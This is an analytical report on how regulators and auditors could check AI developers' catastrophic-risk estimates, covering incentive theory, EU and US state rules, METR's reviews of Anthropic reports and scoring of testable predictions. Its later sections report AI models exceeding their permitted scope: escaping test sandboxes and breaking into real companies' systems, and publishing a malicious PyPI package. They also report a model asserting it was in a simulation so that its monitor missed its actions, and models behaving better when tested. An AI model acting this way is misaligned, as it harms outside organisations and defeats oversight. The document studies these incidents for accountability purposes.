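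Penalties for withheld evidence that surfaces later are aimed at a developer that runs a worrying test and leaves it out of the file. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models this choice. Suppose a misleading file earns V if it succeeds and costs L if the auditor detects it, which happens with probability q. If honest and misleading files cost the same to write, misleading the auditor doesn't pay when

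q(V + L) ≥ V.

If approval is worth $1 billion, the penalty needed to deter dishonesty is at least $9 billion when the chance of detection is 1 in 10, and at least $99 billion when it is 1 in 100. A former employee or a lawsuit might well reveal a hidden test, so a large penalty could deter a developer from hiding one. But if a developer discloses all its evidence and then dishonestly chooses five low inputs, there is no hidden evidence to find, so the chance of detection is close to zero and no realistic fine would be large enough to deter it.

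The paper adds that checks don't need to be perfect or frequent if the auditor also rejects whatever can't be verified. An auditor who applied this rule strictly would reject every estimate of catastrophic risk that relies on expert judgment.

Penalties can also discourage developers from admitting that an earlier estimate was too low. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that the more a bank had underreported its risk in the past, the less likely it was to report switching to a model that would raise its capital requirements. A developer that has published a low estimate may similarly avoid a better method that would reveal the error. A regulator could reduce the penalty for developers that correct their estimates before anyone else finds the problem.

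### Why rewarding the measurable part can backfire

In Eisenhardt's theory, set out in *Control* (1985), an organisation can reward behaviour if it knows which behaviour is needed, or reward results if it can measure them. If it can do neither, it has to rely on people who already share its goals, which some theorists call "clan" control.

Eisenhardt tested the theory's predictions about behaviour and results on 54 shops in a Californian shopping centre. Where customers needed more service, which is hard to specify or monitor, shops were more likely to pay commission than a plain salary. The type of work and three other factors correctly predicted how 83% of the shops paid their staff, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common system.

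A shop that can't specify good service can still judge its staff by their sales. A regulator can't specify a procedure that reliably produces the right estimate of catastrophic risk, and it can't wait for the outcome to judge the estimate. It also doesn't hire the developer's analysts, so it can't choose people who share its goals. An independent profession of AI risk analysts, with its own training and the power to expel members, might come closest to supplying such people, but Eisenhardt notes that shared values take a long time to build.

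Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding one part of a job draws attention away from the others. Their example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In their model, incentives for one part of a job should be weaker when other parts that compete for the same time are harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even when some of the work is easy to measure.

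An auditor can easily grade a risk analysis on its sources and arithmetic, but not on the hours someone spent looking for missing scenarios. If a high grade is worth a lot of money, analysts will probably spend those hours on the sources and arithmetic instead. This is an argument for setting a pass mark for basic quality rather than paying a large reward for every extra point.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by removing the rewards for competing ones. If analysts get a bonus when a model is released, the people who choose the inputs gain from a low estimate. An auditor can check the analysts' contracts for such bonuses, and a regulator could ban them. The company would still benefit from a low number, but its analysts would have less reason to favor one.

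In their model, it is also better to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. One team could be graded on documenting the analysis, while another looked for new scenarios on a fixed salary.

A grade that depends on an auditor's opinion can also reward agreeing with the auditor. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to agree with their supervisor, and that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep them honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. The conflict is therefore avoidable in theory, but an ordinary grade from an auditor with known views is far from an optimal contract.

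### When AI writes the documentation

A clear, thorough and consistent file used to be some evidence of careful work, because somebody had to spend weeks writing it. A language model can now produce such a file quickly from a few notes and a desired conclusion.

This affects the calculation about misleading files. If an honest file costs H to produce and a misleading one costs M, misleading the auditor doesn't pay when

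q(V + L) ≥ V + H − M.

When a misleading file takes more work than an honest one because someone has to make the false reasons fit together, the extra cost helps deter it. (The inequality printed in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* has the two costs the wrong way round.) AI can remove much of that extra cost, but it was never much of a deterrent with $1 billion at stake. If a misleading file costs an extra $5 million and the penalty is $9 billion, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls only from 10% to 9.95%.

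The auditor loses more, because the quality of the writing no longer reveals much. Human reviewers already tended to give higher marks to longer comments, and long text now takes almost no effort to produce. If the audit standard is public, a developer can also generate a hundred versions of its analysis, have another model grade them and submit the one with the highest grade. That version would probably get a better grade than the first draft, even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

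An auditor could also use a language model, giving it the developer's evidence and asking for the strongest case that the risk is 1 in 31. If the result is as convincing as the developer's case for 1 in 32,000, the quality of the argument gives the auditor no reason to trust either number. But comparing the two cases would show exactly which inputs differ, and the auditor could spend the rest of the audit on those.

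## What AI developers are now held accountable for

A regulator can hold a developer accountable for publishing a document, for following its own written procedure, for the quality of its risk analysis, or for results. Most current rules concentrate on documents and procedures.

Suppose a developer believes its yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 32,000 by taking all five inputs from the bottom of their ranges. If it only has to publish a risk report, it meets that duty by posting the report on its website. If it also has to follow its own procedure, and the procedure requires two experts to review every estimate, it must also get those two reviews. Neither duty gives an enforcer grounds to object to the inputs. A regulator who can judge the quality of the analysis could object, and could ask why the estimate assumes that every attacker is an amateur. Holding the developer accountable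 for outcomes would mean penalising it for an estimate that proved too low, but a penalty imposed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

A developer that has to follow its own procedure sets the standard it is judged by. If it promises ten safety tests and runs nine, it has broken its promise, while a competitor that promised two and ran two has not. The careful company may respond by promising less next year. Still, outsiders can't criticise an analysis they have never seen, and a written promise gives a court something definite to compare with what the company did.

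### The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. California enacted SB 53, its law on advanced AI, in September 2025. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

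| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Safety framework and a report on each model | Safety framework and a transparency report on each model | Same as SB 53 |
| Numerical estimate of risk | Optional | Not required | Not required |
| Who receives the analysis | The EU's AI Office, almost in full | The public and a state office, in summary | The public, in summary |
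| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What the rules mainly judge | Quality of the analysis, at least on paper | Publication and following one's own framework | Publication and following one's own framework |

The Code is the most demanding of the three. Its text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to write a report on each model before putting it on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties, describe its risk modelling, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This material would be very useful to an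 auditor checking a figure for how often safeguards fail.

The developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but can do so in words instead of numbers. A score of "moderate" is acceptable, and so is "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. If one developer believed the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 and another believed it was 1 in 32,000, both could honestly write "unlikely". Developers don't need a numerical probability to decide whether a risk is acceptable either. They normally compare the model with a set of capability tiers and add a safety margin.

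The methods must be at least "state of the art". Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI, so a developer and a regulator could each defend a different method as meeting this standard.

Results play a small part in the Code. The safety margin should allow for how accurate similar assessments have been, and developers must forecast when one of their models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which the Code's signatories considered combining these forecasts into an industry-wide view. But the chapter does not penalise a developer merely because an estimate turns out to be wrong.

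The AI Office, part of the European Commission, doesn't have to approve a report before the model comes out. It may let a developer acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. Independent evaluators must normally test the model, but checking whether the risk estimate follows from the tests isn't part of their job. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified can go without independent evaluators, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

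The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order changes and impose fines. The Code is voluntary, so any fine would be for breaking the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code isn't conclusive proof of complying with the Act. Since the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks, a careless analysis could in principle lead to a fine. For now, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", and says it may use its enforcement powers where those aren't sufficient.

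California's law requires less. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model could be dangerous, but each developer sets its own thresholds. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new model.

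SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition doesn't include a probability threshold for a material risk. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office must review incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to review these summaries.

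SB 53 does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This would seem to cover a company that tells the public the risk is 1 in 32,000 while believing it is 1 in 1,000. However, the ban exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so analysts who have persuaded themselves to accept five low but defensible inputs would probably be exempt. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law firm Steptoe's examples of violations are failures to publish the framework, make the required disclosures or report incidents.

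New York will require the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules, which may eventually add requirements. The state originally considered a tougher law, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That law would also have required a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version follows California's approach instead.

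Illinois's bill SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with its requirements, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The auditor might discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could still pass.

Fines on this scale would rarely deter a dishonest estimate by themselves. Suppose a misleading report is worth $1 billion to a developer, but if someone exposes the report, the developer loses that gain and pays a $1 million fine. By the earlier inequality, q(V + L) ≥ V, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 99.9% to make dishonesty unprofitable. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If the misleading report were worth €1 billion, the required chance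 of exposure would fall to 62.5%, which is still high for an estimate that observations are unlikely to contradict. Lawsuits, bad publicity or an order to withdraw the model could cost far more than the fine.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, licensed outside assessors would come closer to judging the analysis itself. The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order by President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

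### When outsiders reviewed a developer's risk reports

The closest thing to a process audit of catastrophic AI risk is a series of reviews by METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) published the first in October 2025, on a pilot report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Two more followed in 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6.

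METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible". METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR therefore had much better access than a reader of the published report.

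METR objected mainly to Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so there could be more. It also complained that Anthropic offered very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do unaided. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

Some of Anthropic's answers changed METR's mind in ways that a grade for the written report would not reflect. Anthropic said privately that its experiments testing whether the model could secretly carry out side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

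Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had focused on one stage of training as the source of dangerous goals, when other stages could produce them too.

In the other review, METR examined the employee survey again. Anthropic had also argued, in a wider risk report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to measure much of the model's ability, so the company relied mainly on survey answers from the same 16 people. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. This time METR obtained the survey questions and summaries of how Anthropic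 had followed up on the answers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked perfect even if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%. The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

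Five employees had originally given more worrying answers; three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR had accepted that all five changed their answers. With the extra material, it found that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and dropped this objection from an updated version of its review.

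The error affected only one of 16 answers, but its discovery shows what access can achieve. METR missed the error despite reading the unredacted sabotage report closely, and the public could not have found it.

METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, yet agreed that the risk was very low. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. This complicates the case for auditing, because an auditor who judged only the evidence in the report would have rejected an analysis whose conclusion METR accepted.

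METR said it was also more confident about sabotage because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without a major incident is too little evidence to tell a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 32,000. It is better evidence about what the model can do, because many people were using it and some would probably have noticed if it could replace a researcher. But none of this evidence existed when Anthropic decided to release the model. An auditor who had to decide beforehand would have had only the survey and whatever tests there was time to run.

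In both cases, the review improved what Anthropic had written or was about to write, but Anthropic's conclusion stayed the same. Anthropic stated that conclusion in words, so METR had no probability to check. "Very low" could describe any figure in the earlier example, from 1 in 1,000 down.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either review. It removed nothing from the one on automated research, and METR reworded one minor point in the other to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Until they do, the public can't know whether the reviews it sees are typical of those that companies receive. A developer can also decide not to have a review. Anthropic published its next big risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request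 an outside review but hadn't used it.

### Auditors inside and outside the company

One proposal is for each developer to set up an internal audit team, as banks and listed companies do. The team would report directly to the board, so it wouldn't depend on the managers whose work it checks. The EU Code already requires developers to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such a team could see more than most outsiders and check the company's work more continuously.

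Internal auditors work for the same company as the people who want a low estimate. Gomez and colleagues suggest a mixed team, in which a permanent head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. This should help, although the outsiders would still depend on the company for their next contract.

Cost may influence what the team examines. According to Gomez and colleagues, testing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly. Checking governance, such as who has the power to stop a release, is cheaper and stays valid for longer. A company with a limited budget could easily drift towards the cheaper checks, which is the pattern Michael Power described. Timing is also a problem because a major model appears about every 110 days, which means about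 three between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues would therefore audit fast-changing parts of the company more often than stable ones.

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessors, who work for an outside organisation but have access similar to an employee's and are usually based in the developer's offices. Two trials took place in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

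The OpenAI trial also showed how limited this access can be. The assessors couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded assessors.

Developers have reasons to object to having assessors in their offices. Assessors may see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. They also take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries, including nuclear power and banking, already manage these problems. A developer can supervise assessors, keep them away from unrelated work, restrict what they take home, and make them wait before joining a competitor. Both sides can agree beforehand on how to publish findings,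 and standard contracts would save time.

To protect the assessors' independence, Charnock and colleagues want them to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if necessary, to the government. These terms would clearly improve on METR's agreement with Anthropic.

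Embedded assessors would be most useful to a risk estimate for checking safeguards. They could plant harmful activity and count how much of it the monitoring missed, which would improve at least one input to the estimate. They might also hear doubts missing from the written analysis. But they would know no more than anyone else about the probability that an attack succeeds or becomes a catastrophe.

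A separate auditing body would be further from the developer's influence, but it would need clients. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. That may be difficult to achieve in a small market. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a large part of its income.

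A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code. The drafters wanted to address the shortage of expertise by hiring more aggressively. They wanted about 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit and recommended copying the UK's AI Security Institute, which had used head-hunters and salaries unusually high for government to attract experts from leading AI companies.

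An independent body could also write the risk analysis instead of reviewing the developer's. METR made an early attempt in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because one assessor applied the same definitions to all four, the results should be easier to compare.

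## Combining audits with results that can be checked

METR had to judge Anthropic's "very low" risk estimate without a result to compare it with. But a probability of catastrophe depends on smaller claims, and some of those can be checked against results within weeks. A regulator could score those and audit the rest.

### The predictions inside a catastrophe estimate

The developer with an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 expects 10 serious attempts to misuse its model each year. It gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the four steps between an attempt and a catastrophe. These figures imply how often each step should happen.

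| Event | Expected number a year |
|---|---|
| Serious attempt at misuse | 10 |
| Attempt in which the model can give decisive help | 1 |
| That help also gets past the safeguards | 0.1 |
| The attempt also succeeds | 0.01 |
| The harm is also catastrophic | 0.001 |

One year is enough to check the estimated number of attempts. If attempts are independent and average 10 a year, the chance of seeing 20 or more in a year is about 1 in 290, so seeing 20 would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. An attempt should get past the safeguards and obtain help about once a decade at one developer, or once a year across ten similar ones. Successful attacks, even those that fall short of a catastrophe, are too rare to check by waiting for them.

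Some of the necessary data already exists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. Readers could use reports like this to test a risk analysis if the developer had said beforehand how many operations it expected to find, although the reports leave out any attempts that nobody noticed.

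### When testers break through 30 times in 100

Suppose the developer predicts that 10% of attacks will get past its safeguards. Outside testers then make 100 attempts, and 30 succeed. If the true rate were 10%, a result this bad would happen about once in 40 million such tests, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Either the prediction was wrong or the testers attacked something different from what the developer had in mind.

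If the test was a fair one, 0.3 should replace 0.1 in the calculation:

10 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003,

or about 1 in 330. After 100 trials the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, which gives a yearly risk between 1 in 460 and 1 in 250 if nothing else changes.

| Input | Before | After | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 | Attempts that monitoring noticed |
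| Model can give decisive help | 0.1 | 0.1 | None from this test |
| Safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 attacks by outside testers |
| Attempt then succeeds | 0.1 | 0.1 | Expert judgment |
| Harm is catastrophic | 0.1 | 0.1 | Expert judgment |
| Yearly risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 | |

If one team chose all five inputs and was too optimistic by a factor of three about the one that outsiders tested, it may also have been too optimistic about the four that stayed the same. Raising each of those four by 20% would double the risk again, to about 1 in 160. No formula can determine how much to raise them, but an auditor can ask who chose the inputs and whether the inputs relied on the same assumptions.

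The test counts more heavily against a developer that halved every input to reach 1 in 32,000, because that developer must have predicted a failure rate of 5%. Replacing 5% with 30% raises the estimate sixfold, to about 1 in 5,300, which is above a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The developer can no longer choose this input, though the test doesn't show that the other four are too low.

Scoring the prediction also gives the developer a reason to report it honestly. Averaged over the 100 attacks, a prediction of 10% has a Brier score of 0.50, and a prediction of 5% has a worse score of 0.545. That difference is more than 20,000 times what the developer could expect to gain per year from honesty if the Brier score were applied to the catastrophe itself. The developer also learns its score as soon as the test ends.

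How much a test result should change the total risk depends on the structure of the analysis, which the test doesn't check. If every attacker gets ten independent tries, the risk was about 1 in 150 before the test. A result that triples the failure rate for each try raises the risk only to about 1 in 100, because most persistent attackers were already getting through.

A failure rate also applies only where the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a large gap in their coverage. If 5% of attempts reached a model with no safeguards, a 10% failure rate on the rest would mean 14.5% overall. An auditor who reads the configuration records might find such a gap, which testers attacking the normal product would never see.

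### Checking earlier risk reports against the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It came nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own models' escape. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

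All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

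These incidents could prove Anthropic's earlier risk reports wrong only if they contradicted a prediction in those reports. The summary of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives sabotage the same "very low" rating that METR reviewed. That rating is too vague to score. The summary also says the company did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals. The September assessment did not contradict that belief, since it found no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

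In an April update on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic came closer to a prediction when it considered what would happen if the model tried to copy itself to an outside server. It said that monitoring would probably detect a failed attempt, and that the most likely cause would be the model going to extremes to get around an obstacle to finishing a task. The incidents loosely fit this second expectation, since the models acted recklessly to complete an exercise. But no model copied itself, and none of the four incidents involved Mythos Preview, so they don't really test either statement. The update also has a section on observations that could change the assessment, which mentions new training runs but doesn't name any test result that would raise or lower the rating.

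Anthropic did run one useful check afterwards. It showed transcripts of the three original incidents to the monitor it uses to review its models' work, and found that the monitor would have caught two of them but probably missed the one involving Mythos 5, where it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Without the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer that had estimated a 95% chance of catching each incident would have scored well on two and very badly on the third.

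Anthropic also changed a published rating after the incidents. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. According to The Next Web, the company added that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating. Regulators should want developers to revise their estimates after bad results, but without numbers, nobody can tell whether the estimate rose by a tenth or tenfold.

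The main failure was that nobody had thought of the situation, and scoring would not have prevented it because forecasters can only be scored on questions that somebody asks. Anthropic's tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When the company built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

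Results can also arrive late. The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, six months after rating that model's risk. A count of known incidents in the spring would have found none. Zvi makes a similar objection to the August risk report, which relies on Anthropic noticing if its models misbehave. About 141,000 test runs might have had internet access, and Anthropic found the break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review.

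The meaning of a result can also be unclear. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation. A developer has an interest in how outsiders classify its incidents, so somebody else should classify them. METR has agreed to investigate these four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

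When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Outsiders could test this claim by comparing the two models' incidents, but only if OpenAI also publishes how much work each model did, because ten incidents in 50 million tasks would be a much better record than ten in 10 million.

### The UK's December cyber test

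Capability tests produce results sooner than incidents do, and outsiders can run them. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 solves out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

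Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI's warning is consistent with that finding, but it would have been equally consistent with the models falling short. A stated probability of 70% would have received a Brier score of 0.18 if the model reached the level and 0.98 if it didn't, where lower is better.

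Other test results could also have been forecast questions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so a forecaster who relied on the labels to predict the opposite would have lost points.

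Suppose the developer in the example is estimating the risk from cyberattacks. AISI switched the safeguards off, so its test is evidence about whether the model can give decisive help, not whether the safeguards would block it. If the developer concluded that its model could nearly always help decisively, the input for decisive help would rise from 0.1 to almost 1, which would raise the estimated yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

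That may be too large a change, because Zero Energy had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test doesn't change the last two probabilities, because taking over a simulated company doesn't show how often a real attack would cause a catastrophe.

### Weighting experts by their record

Those last two probabilities will still come from experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

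For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and in each of the two gaps between them 45% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

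Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. For Anna, one true value falls below her range, four fall in the lower gap and five in the upper gap. For Ben, three fall below his range, two in the lower gap, three in the upper gap and two above his range. Anna's calibration score is 0.68 and Ben's is 0.014. Even if Ben's ranges are narrow enough to give him twice Anna's information score, Anna gets 96% of the weight.

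Suppose Anna gives an attempt that gets past the safeguards a 0.5 chance of succeeding, and Ben gives it 0.01. Their plain average is about 0.26. The classical model gives 0.48, or 0.03 if their records were swapped. Their answers to ten seed questions can therefore change the estimate of catastrophic risk by a factor of 16.

We have good reason not to treat all experts alike. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reported that 227 of 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is well calibrated.

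Researchers disagree more about whether performance weights improve the combined answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but only when the same seed questions both set the weights and tested them. Robert Clemen had criticised this kind of evidence in 2008. He left out one seed question, set the weights with the rest, tested them on the omitted question, and found no consistent advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that leaving out a question favours the experts who did badly on it, which biases the test against performance weights.

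Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely by chance. But the score multiplied calibration by information. On the test questions, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights and scored higher because their ranges were much narrower. That tradeoff may suit an engineer who needs a usable number, but it is worse for a regulator, who would probably rather have a wide range that contains the truth.

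This validation method also compares seed questions only with other seed questions. In food safety, experts can answer seed questions that closely resemble the target question. For AI, a seed question might be how many runs of Zero Energy the next model will complete. That is a reasonable test of what someone knows about capabilities, but a poor test of whether they know how often an attack would kill thousands of people.

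### Predicting another group's estimate

*Reciprocal Scoring*, by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2021), proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting the median estimate of another skilled group, which in turn tries to predict theirs. This method doesn't need seed questions. The groups can't communicate, but if each expects the other to be careful and well informed, the obvious way to match is for both to give their best estimate of the truth.

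In a test on questions that did resolve, forecasters working under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than forecasters with neither incentive. In a second study, skilled forecasters used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody can fully resolve that question, because a country can't go back and try the policies it rejected.

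The method fails when both groups share an error. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and both groups believe it is 1 in 32,000, everyone gets an excellent score. A forecaster who spots the mistake scores better by giving the wrong estimate anyway, unless she expects people in the other group to spot it too. Her best answer also depends on which group she has to predict, because specialists and superforecasters can disagree widely, as they did about extinction in the 2022 tournament.

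Rewarding agreement would encourage a developer to withhold private evidence. A better approach would be to give the developer's full file to two independent groups and have each predict the other's estimate. Each group would then know that the other had also seen the private evidence. A regulator could treat a large gap between the groups' estimates and the developer's as a reason to investigate.

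### A hybrid scheme for developers

A hybrid scheme could divide the work as follows.

| Part of the analysis | What the auditor examines | What the regulator scores |
|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios | Omissions, using an independent list | Nothing directly, though incidents can reveal omissions |
| How the steps combine | Dependence, repeated tries, arithmetic | Nothing |
| Number of attempts | Records, and what monitoring misses | Yearly counts |
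| Decisive help from the model | Whether the tests match the scenario | Predicted results of future tests |
| Safeguards | Where they are switched on | Predicted failure rate under outside attack |
| Success and severity | Choice of experts and questions | Experts' answers to seed questions |

The order of events matters as much as the division. Before the tests, the developer would submit its analysis, with a probability or range for every input and a prediction for every test. It would also agree to a rule for updating the estimate, such as using the upper end of the plausible range. Under that rule, if 30 of 100 attacks succeeded, the developer would use 0.4 as the probability of success, which would raise the estimated yearly risk to 1 in 250. Outside testers would then run the tests.

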